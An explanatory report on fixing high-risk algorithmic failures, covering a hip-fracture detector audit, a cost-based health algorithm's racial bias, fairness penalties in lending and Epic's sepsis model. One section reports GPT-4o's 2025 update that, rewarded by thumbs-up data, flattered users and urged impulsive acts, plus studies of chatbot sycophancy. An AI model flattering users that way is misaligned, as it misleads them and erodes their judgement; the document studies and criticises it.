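# How High-Risk Algorithmic Failures Are Remedied: Retraining, Changed Outputs, Monitoring and Limits on Use

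## What is a high-risk algorithmic failure, and which parts of a system can be changed?

Hospitals, police forces, welfare offices, landlords and banks use algorithms to make or guide decisions about people. An algorithm may estimate whether an x-ray shows a broken bone or whether a card payment is fraudulent, and a person or another machine then acts on the estimate. Some estimates are wrong, and the failure is high-risk when the error can damage someone's health or deprive them of their liberty, income or home. The organisations responsible can change the algorithm, change how its output is used, monitor it more closely, limit it to fewer cases or stop using it.

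*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a guide to finding errors in clinical AI, defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including one that departs from expected performance or can cause harm if nobody catches it in time. It also counts correct outputs that rest on a flawed process, because the same process is likely to produce wrong outputs later. Its example is a skin-cancer detector that responds to the marks surgeons draw on skin instead of to the lesion. It calls errors that recur under particular conditions a failure mode. Developers can do more about a failure mode than about a one-off error, because they can look for the conditions under which it occurs.

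*Manage*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A rare error can therefore be high-risk if it kills someone, as can a milder error that affects enough people.

### One x-ray through a system

A hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, Australia, is a good example of a system's parts because some of its developers also audited it and published its faults. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested it on stored x-rays, before any use on patients. Suppose an elderly woman comes to an emergency department after a fall and a radiographer takes a frontal x-ray of her pelvis.

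The system's **target**, the quantity its developers train it to predict, is whether the hip is broken. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first x-ray, and some of them do have a fracture. Labels based only on the first x-ray report would mark those broken hips as healthy, so for the test x-rays the researchers combined x-ray reports with later scans and surgical records, over at least six months of follow-up. In many other systems, the target is only a stand-in for what the users care about.

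The **training data** were 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 11% of them with fractures. The developers left out hips with metal implants because they considered them a different kind of case, so the system cannot assess a patient with a hip replacement. It detects images with implants and sets them aside.

The **model** is a neural network with 172 layers, in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to minimize an objective function, which measures the gap between predictions and labels. Retraining means fitting all or part of the model again on new, added or reweighted data.

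The model gives the woman's film a **score**, and the system reports a fracture if that score is at or above a **threshold** of 0.62. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, explains that the team chose the threshold at which the model would catch as large a share of fractures as the best human reader. The team set it on development data to avoid tuning the system to the data used to test it.

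Other parts of the system are outside the software. The **presentation** is how the output is shown, for instance whether a doctor sees only a yes or no, or the score as well. The output informs a **decision**, here admission under an orthopaedic team, with further imaging if necessary. The **setting** is where the system is used. In an emergency department, side-view films and CT scans are often not immediately available, and doctors often start treatment before a radiologist has written a formal report, so there may be fewer checks to catch an error than elsewhere. Developers describe the purpose, users, patients and setting for which they offer a system in a statement of its intended use.

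A remedy can act at any of these points, and often at several for the same fault. If the system misses fractures, its developers can retrain it or lower its threshold for flagging them, and a hospital can have a radiologist read every X-ray the system marks negative. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms, took this broad view in a statement to a US Senate forum, *Dealing with High Impact AI* (O'Neil, 2023). She treats an algorithm as a system deployed in the real world and asks who uses it, on whom and for what decisions.

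### Counting the errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran the detector on 400 emergency X-rays, half with fractures and half without. It caught 191 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 95.5%, and cleared 199 of the 200 sound hips, a specificity of 99.5%. The nine fractures it missed are false negatives, and the one sound hip it flagged is a false positive.

A single error rate can hide a group of cases on which a system does badly, so auditors also count errors by subgroup. The team had planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture, and these showed nothing alarming. Data on race and ethnicity were not available. A radiologist then reviewed the errors one by one and noticed that hips with abnormal bones or joints appeared disproportionately often. The team rechecked the whole set and found six X-rays of such hips, showing either Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone,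 or severe deformity of the femoral head.

| Films | Number | Correct | False negatives | False positives | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 390 | 9 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Abnormal bones or joints | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| All others | 394 | 387 | 7 | 0 | 1.8% |

The 50% error rate is uncertain because it comes from three errors in six films, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also found this group by looking at errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, but say an audit is meant to discover where a system might fail. That is reasonable as long as somebody follows up on the findings. Even 12% is several times the overall error rate, which is reason enough to collect more films of this kind.

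Liu and colleagues report that the auditors called for further monitoring of false positives in deformed hips. If monitoring confirmed a failure mode, the developers could change the intended use to exclude such patients. The model would stay the same, and doctors would read those patients' films without it. This works only if someone can recognise the deformity before the algorithm runs. Liu and colleagues also worry that such exclusions could legitimise a two-tier health service, in which some groups get worse care. Whether patients with deformed hips would get worse care depends on whether unaided doctors do better or worse than the detector on the same films.

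The system showed a different fault when it was tested at another hospital. On 81 films from Stanford University Medical Center in California, the detector missed ten of 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75%. It still ranked the films almost perfectly. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen hip without one. The AUC was 0.980 at Stanford and 0.994 in Adelaide. The scores had shifted but mostly kept their order, so the threshold set in Adelaide was too high for Stanford. The researchers judged that the system would have been clinically unusable there at that threshold. When they lowered it from 0.62 to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to about 97% and specificity fell to 88%. They chose the new threshold after seeing the Stanford results, so another hospital would have to find its own.

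The mix of cases also affects the balance between missed fractures and false alarms. Half of the 400 test films showed fractures, compared with 14% of the 4,577 emergency films from which the team drew them. On the larger set, sensitivity was 94.5% and specificity 99.1%, or roughly 35 missed fractures and 35 false alarms. The nine-to-one ratio in the smaller test came mostly from its mix of cases. Anyone deciding which kind of error to reduce needs the counts from the place where the system will run.

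### Ranking the risks

An audit usually turns up more problems than an organisation can deal with at once. One common way to order them comes from engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong and gives each item a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each factor is usually scored from 1 to 10, so the product ranges from 1 to 1,000. The detection scale is easy to get backwards. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies the method to testing, uses 1 when checks are almost certain to catch the failure and 10 when they almost never will.

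Suppose a hospital scores a missed hip fracture at 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, and needless extra scans at 3, 8 and 8. Multiplying the scores gives 192 for both, though few doctors would call the two problems equally urgent. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) use these same scores in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* to show what is wrong with the arithmetic. The scales are only rankings, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. One extra point of severity also adds 24 to the first product but 64 to the second, even though the second problem is milder.

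Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists of risks that two English hospital teams had drawn up for a pair of antibiotics with incidents that staff had reported. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had foreseen, so no formula could have ranked them. Seven of those nine were missed doses.

Liu and colleagues, who recommend the number for medical audits, warn that it does not measure safety and that nobody should set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable. It serves to rank risks and to give later audits a baseline. In the hip audit, the team scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4 and dropped detection, because staff could not easily have spotted most of the errors and the detection scores would all have been similar. The objection from Shebl and colleagues is broader than Liu's warning, because it undermines the ranking as well. The three scores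 are probably more useful kept separate, since each corresponds to a different kind of remedy. Retraining aims to make a failure rarer, human review to make it easier to catch, and a gentler response to a flag to make it less severe.

A risk priority number also does not show whom the failure hurts, which the Ethical Matrix addresses first. O'Neil's firm adapted the matrix from the work of the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*. Auditors choose one use of an algorithm, list everyone it affects, and ask each group how the system could fail or succeed for them. They record the answers in a table with a row for each group and a column for each concern. A subgroup with distinct concerns gets its own row, as patients with Paget's disease might in the hip case.

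The MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East edition of *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* illustrates the method with a payments company whose algorithm flags suspicious transactions. The company then blocks the payment and freezes the customer's account.

| | Algorithm flags an honest payment | Algorithm misses a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers | Major problem: blocked payment, frozen account | Indifferent |
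| Company | Moderate worry: lost business, complaints | Direct harm |

The auditors then colour the cells. Red means that a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or that the algorithm breaks a hard constraint such as a law. Yellow means that there is some ethical concern, and green means that the system meets the stakeholder's aims without raising any ethical concern. The auditors must judge how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how many people it would affect. For example, a frozen account might be yellow for a customer with a second card and red for one who cannot buy food that week, which would be a reason to split the row.

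The table shows that the company and its customers want different errors reduced. A company that looked only at its own row would worry most about missed fraud and might lower the threshold, which would harm its customers. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a slide presentation on a California Assembly committee's website, adds a step to the method, in which the auditors develop statistical tests for each key risk and ways to correct it.

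### Who can change what

Liu and colleagues divide the possible remedies by who has access to the system. The developer builds it and can change its internal workings. The deployer, whom they call the user, runs it on people and usually cannot change those workings.

Developers can retrain the model, ideally on more varied data with extra examples of the cases it gets wrong. If no such data exist, they can give more weight to the examples they have, rebalance the positive and negative cases, or simulate new examples. They can also move the model's decision threshold without retraining, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Or they can change the workflow and the intended use, for example by excluding some types of input, presenting the output differently or requiring more training for users. Some of these changes may require another review by a regulator.

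Deployers can keep the system and add human review, either for every case or only for subgroups on which it is known to perform poorly. They can also modify or limit its use. For example, if a chest x-ray model responds to the letters that mark left and right, a hospital can standardise where staff place them. It can also send certain patients elsewhere. Finally, deployers can withdraw the system, but Liu and colleagues point out that suddenly returning to the old way of working has its own harms, which the deployer should weigh against those of continuing to use the system. Some deployers agree in advance on a hard-stop threshold, a minimum performance below which they stop using the system immediately.

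Neither list includes changing the target. This hardly matters for hip fractures, because a fracture is very nearly what the doctor wants to know about. But when the target is a poor stand-in for what users want to know, retraining on more data may only make the system better at predicting the wrong thing.

Few of these remedies eliminate the risk. NIST defines the residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. An organisation can reduce a risk, avoid it, transfer it (through insurance or a contract, for example) or accept it, and NIST asks organisations to document the residual risk to the system's buyers and end users. How much risk is tolerable depends on law, industry practice and the organisation's own values, so somebody has to decide and be accountable for the decision.

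If the developers had excluded the six abnormal hips, the hip detector would still have made seven errors in the other 394 films, all of them missed fractures. One was a badly displaced break of a kind that people easily see. The best radiologist in the study missed 11 of the 200 fractures, but that doesn't by itself make seven acceptable, because the researchers counted any answer short of "definitely fracture" as a miss, including "likely fracture, needs further imaging". In practice, a doctor who gives that answer orders another scan. If the hospital shows its staff only the detector's yes or no, a fracture that scores below 0.62 is reported as a negative, and the patient may be sent home.

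## What happens when an algorithm is given a different goal?

Developers rarely have a target that matches what users want to know as closely as a broken hip does. A hospital may want to find the patients who most need extra care, but its data contain no record of "need." The developer has to pick a recorded measure that usually rises and falls with need. A model may predict this stand-in very well and still choose the wrong patients. The remedy is to change the training goal, either by choosing another target or by keeping the target and adding a second aim to the objective function.

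### Predicting cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. They are expensive, so hospitals want to offer places to the patients who will benefit most. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed the algorithm, according to the hearing record in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026).

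The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year. Race was not one of its inputs. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, later costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

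To measure bias, the researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If R is the score and Y is some later outcome, the score is unbiased in this sense when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with equal scores should later have the same outcome on average, a property statisticians call calibration. Whether the algorithm was calibrated depended on the choice of outcome, Y.

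| Outcome | Score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year | Top 5% | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two groups had nearly the same costs, but Black patients at the threshold for automatic entry had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Diagnoses can be missing from a record, so the team also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. These showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

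The two results are consistent because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to treat than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty still kept some patients from care, through lack of transport or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also contributed to the gap. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore rank Black patients below equally sick white patients.

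In a statement quoted in NBC News's *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The model did predict cost well, but it was a mistake to use those predictions to measure who needed care.

### What a new target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, in the same way and again without race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They tested each model on the one-third of the data held back from training and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

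| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. A third target, avoidable cost, was a compromise. It was arguably the closest of the three to the programme's purpose, since care management works mainly by preventing emergencies.

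The study's most quoted figure is a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients selected for extra help. The researchers calculated it without training a new model. They took the original scores and compared patients on either side of the 97th percentile. Where a white patient just above the cutoff was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, and they repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to forecast, which no real model would have. The figure therefore shows how large the disparity was, but is little guide to how much of it a new target would remove.

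*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) is among the sources that mistakenly attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The mistake is easy to make because the original study's abstract gives the two percentages as the result of "remedying this disparity" and doesn't mention the swaps. When the researchers did replace cost, the Black share rose by about 13 percentage points, less than half the 29-point rise in the simulation.

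A third result comes from the manufacturer, which heard from the researchers and repeated their analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a cut of 84%. This is the best evidence that the remedy can work at scale, but the test used stored records and did not measure who got into a programme or whether their health improved. Some of the improvement was also probably built in, because the new target included health and bias was measured by counting illnesses.

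Less is public about the product itself. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they were working with the company, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported that New York regulators told UnitedHealth that October to either show that the algorithm, sold as Impact Pro, did not discriminate or stop using it. Obermeyer's written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He also told the senators that it was unclear whether this one was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *The Health 202*. It is therefore also unclear whether any hospital has ever used the corrected version.

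Doctors could correct the old scores but did so only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

### Adding a penalty for disparity

Developers can also leave the target alone and change the formula that training minimises. Ordinarily this formula counts only prediction error, written L(f) for a model f. With a penalty, training looks for the model with the lowest value of

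L(f) + λD(f)

Here D(f) is a measure of disparity between groups. The developers choose the number λ (lambda), which is the most extra error they will accept to reduce that disparity by one unit.

Suppose a lender is choosing among three models that predict who will repay a loan. For each model, L is the number of wrong predictions per 100 applicants, and D is the gap in approval rates between two groups, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

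| Model | L | D | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | **10** | 16 | 22 |
| B | 11 | 6 | 11 | **14** | 17 |
| C | 14 | 1 | 14 | 14.5 | **15** |

The lender gets the model with the lowest total in each column. When λ is zero, disparity adds nothing to the total, so the lender gets model A. Moving from A to B adds one error and narrows the gap by six points, so it lowers the total when λ exceeds 1/6. Moving from B to C adds three errors and narrows the gap by another five points, so it lowers the total only when λ exceeds 3/5. Real training adjusts a model's numbers continuously instead of picking from a list of three, but it involves the same trade-off between errors and disparity.

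A constraint can have a similar effect to a penalty. Training minimises L(f) while keeping D(f) at or below a fixed limit. A limit of six points would give the lender model B. People outside the company may find a limit easier to understand and check than a value of λ, but a tight limit can greatly reduce accuracy if few models meet it.

Someone also has to decide what D measures. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes several candidates. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group. Equalised odds requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a correct prediction, whatever their group. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A score cannot satisfy both equalised odds and calibration except in special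 cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal rates of the outcome, so a penalty on one may worsen the other. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, violated equalised odds, and its maker answered that the score was calibrated.

If the developer had defined D as miscalibration on cost, a penalty would have done little for the cost algorithm, because that miscalibration was already close to zero. A penalty on the gap in health between patients with equal scores could have worked, but it requires data on health, and a developer who has those data can train the model to predict health instead. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise concluded that the fix needed a better target, not a new fitting technique. Penalties make more sense when the target is sound but the model's errors or decisions still fall unevenly across groups.

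### How lenders search for a fairer model

Penalizing disparity during training requires data on race or sex, which American lenders are wary of using. US law forbids them to base decisions on such characteristics, a practice known as disparate treatment. The law has also long restricted disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a group and the lender cannot justify it by a business need. A lender that finds a disparate impact therefore often looks for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

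For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how this search works. Most described drop-one analysis as their main method. An analyst removes one input, retrains the model and checks whether the gap has narrowed without much loss of performance, then does the same for the next input. Several people said this no longer works on complex models, probably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information as the removed one.

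A few lenders search far more widely, building thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. They pick the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the benchmark. Some use race data only to compare models after training, which their lawyers accept more readily than using it to train them. One engineer's firm went further and used generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, and found them far more effective than drop-one analysis.

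Many firms limit the search because they fear breaking the rule on disparate treatment. They keep data on race away from the people who build the models, and a separate compliance team runs the tests. At some firms the modellers cannot see the results either. One engineer said compliance would tell modellers to change a model but they "wouldn't know how to change it". Another firm gives its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but restricts how often they can run it, in case repeated runs reveal the data on race. Black and colleagues think lenders overestimate the legal risk of newer methods, but lenders are the ones who face lawsuits if they misjudge it.

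The data are also poor. Outside mortgages, lenders generally do not ask borrowers their race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. They mostly test for discrimination by race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics too.

Money is the other main limit. Executives can decline a fairer model because it would cost too much, and some firms refuse any drop in performance. A vendor described modellers who would care about a change of 0.000001 in the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people. Another vendor pointed out that firms may let a model's performance drift down by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. A firm that tolerates such a loss for months can hardly argue that a smaller one makes a model unusable.

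Some lenders' tests would miss the kind of flaw the cost algorithm had. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the rates in past data, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. Optum's model would have passed an equivalent test on cost. Searches for less discriminatory models generally keep loan default as the target and change how the model predicts it.

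Regulators drive much of this work because they can send examiners into a bank without waiting for a complaint. This gets the tests done, but one engineer said that many institutions mainly want "a credible performance" of searching. One of the researchers, writing in Elicitation's *(Un)supervised*, adds that much effort goes into paperwork justifying a disparity instead of reducing it. Regulatory pressure has also weakened because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator here, has removed liability for disparate impact from its lending rule, although courts have consistently read the underlying law as forbidding disparate impact. The study's interviews cannot show how much disparity any of these searches removed, and they did not include smaller lenders or state regulators.

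### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

A chatbot is trained toward several goals at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains its models on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the reply. How much weight the company gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

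In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after a reply. Adding such a signal can change which reply scores highest. In a hypothetical example, a user describes a reckless business plan. The older signals give an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the older signals, the honest reply scores higher, by 10 to 9.5. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, by 14 to 12, even though each signal still gives the same points.

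OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made this worse. It called this an early assessment and said that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed.

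Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI had just added to training, so they were poorly suited to detecting excessive flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

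By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without retraining. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was fast because the older model was ready to use. It removed the faulty goal from use, but OpenAI still had to work out a better one.

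OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised that future training would steer models explicitly away from flattery and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. Before releases, it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers and in some cases let volunteers try a model. These promises do not show whether later models flatter people less.

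### Flattery in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026) suggests that the problem is much wider than one update. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues gave real requests for advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and compared the replies with people's. According to Lee's Korean summary, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), people endorsed what the user had done in 39% of cases, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 online forum stories in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Companies have since released newer models, so these numbers may not describe the latest ones.

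The researchers also ran experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. They also trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. OpenAI plans to rely on long-term satisfaction, but if people return to a chatbot because it takes their side, that signal could reward flattery just as the thumbs-up did.

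Other attempts to make chatbots pleasant may have a similar effect. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring flattery, cites an April 2026 Nature article whose title states that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Researchers are still studying what causes sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looks at the preference data used in training, how developers score replies, and what a chatbot stores about its user. The title of another paper, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), suggests that it puts less of the blame on the preference data.

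Flattery is also hard to measure with a single number. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses three tests. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second checks whether it adopts the user's political or philosophical opinions, and the third checks whether it validates the user socially. A developer who added a penalty for the first kind of flattery could easily leave the other two unchanged.

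### Is any measurable target good enough?

One objection to changing an algorithm's goal is that developers only replace one flawed measure with another. Cost is a poor measure of need, but a count of illnesses may be too, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Long-term satisfaction may be no better a goal than a thumbs-up. Obermeyer and colleagues say that there is no single, precise way to measure health.

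The choice of target matters even though no target is perfect. Algorithms trained on three defensible targets all predicted health and cost reasonably well, but the groups they ranked highest ranged from 14.1% to 26.7% Black. The researchers had no perfect measure of need, but they could still tell that cost was a bad target by checking the scores against blood tests and other records that the algorithm had not been trained to predict. A developer can check a new target the same way. If several imperfect measures, each wrong for different reasons, all identify the same group of patients, that is fairly good evidence that those patients need help.

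Obermeyer proposes that a developer whose algorithm predicts cost should not be allowed to market it as predicting health needs. Buyers could then at least see how the algorithm's target differs from what they want. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to go further and record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why. They argue that the choice is a matter of policy even when it looks technical. The cost algorithm supports their argument, since a health system that mainly wants to save money and one that mainly wants to treat the sickest could reasonably prefer different rows of the same table.

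The objection is strongest where every available record has the same distortion. Police data show the crimes police found, and police find more crime where they look more. Arrest and stop records may both reflect this, so one is a poor check on the other. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) argues that a more accurate model would not solve many of the ethical problems of predictive policing, and that some problems should not be handed to an algorithm at all. If nobody can find a target that passes an independent check, the people in charge have to limit the system's use or do without it.

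## When does retraining on new data fix a failure, and when does it cause another?

A model with a sound target can still fail because its training data did not resemble the cases it is later used on. Some kinds of case may have been too rare in the data, or the data may have come from another hospital or another decade. Developers can then keep the target and retrain the model on new data that contain the missing information. Retraining does not fix the failure if the new records have the same wrong labels as the old ones, and it can make the model worse if the model's own use has changed what the records show.

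### Ways to change the training data

To add failing cases to the Adelaide hip detector's training data, the developers would collect more X-rays of deformed hips, use later scans to establish which hips were broken, and set some X-rays aside for testing. They would mix the rest with the original X-rays, so that training on deformed hips did not make the model worse at reading ordinary ones, and retrain it. Then they would test it on both kinds of hip.

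When developers reweight their existing examples instead, training minimises

L(f) = Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the data on case i, yᵢ is its true outcome, ℓ is the error in the model's prediction, and wᵢ is the case's weight. In ordinary training every weight is 1. A case with a weight of 4 counts as much as four identical cases.

Suppose 100 patients have the same test results. Eight of the 80 in group A are ill (10%), as are eight of the 20 in group B (40%). The model has no input that separates the groups, so its best estimate for everyone is 16%. A hospital that treats patients whose estimated risk is above 20% would treat nobody and miss all 16 who are ill. Retraining the model with a weight of 4 on each patient in group B raises the estimate to (8 + 4 × 8) / (80 + 4 × 20), or 25%. The hospital would then treat all 100 patients, including 84 who are well, 72 of them in group A.

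The weights moved the shared estimate closer to group B's rate and further from group A's without adding any information, and the new estimate overstates the overall rate of illness. With a further test that separated the groups, the model could predict 10% for group A and 40% for group B without any weights.

Rebalancing applies the same idea to outcomes. If 2% of patients are ill, a model can be 98% accurate by predicting that no one is ill, so developers often train on a larger share of ill patients. The model's scores are then too high for the real population, and somebody has to correct them or choose a new threshold. Liu and colleagues note that generative models can now simulate cases as images and text as well as tables of data, but simulated cases are useful only if they resemble real ones.

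Developers can fine-tune a model instead of retraining it from scratch, which means they continue training the existing model on a smaller set of new examples. A hospital can fine-tune a model on data from its own past patients, and chatbot companies use fine-tuning to change how a large model answers.

### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

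*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

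Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore predicted when doctors would recognise sepsis, although they least need help with cases they already recognise. Its inputs had a similar flaw, because they included antibiotics. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicions. Retraining on more records of the same kind would have preserved these faults.

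Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. An Epic spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model. Epic also switched to a more flexible type of model, built from many small decision trees, and let hospitals train it on their own patients. Local training made sense because University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* had reported that the first version's performance varied across nine hospitals.

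*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, trained a sepsis model locally. Epic supplied the model's design and list of inputs. The hospitals matched each input to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 patient visits from early 2023. They then ran it for almost six months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to doctors.

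*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested locally trained versions on 227,091 visits in four other health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local training at three hospitals around Boston.

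| Test | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2, local training | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, local training | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 15% |

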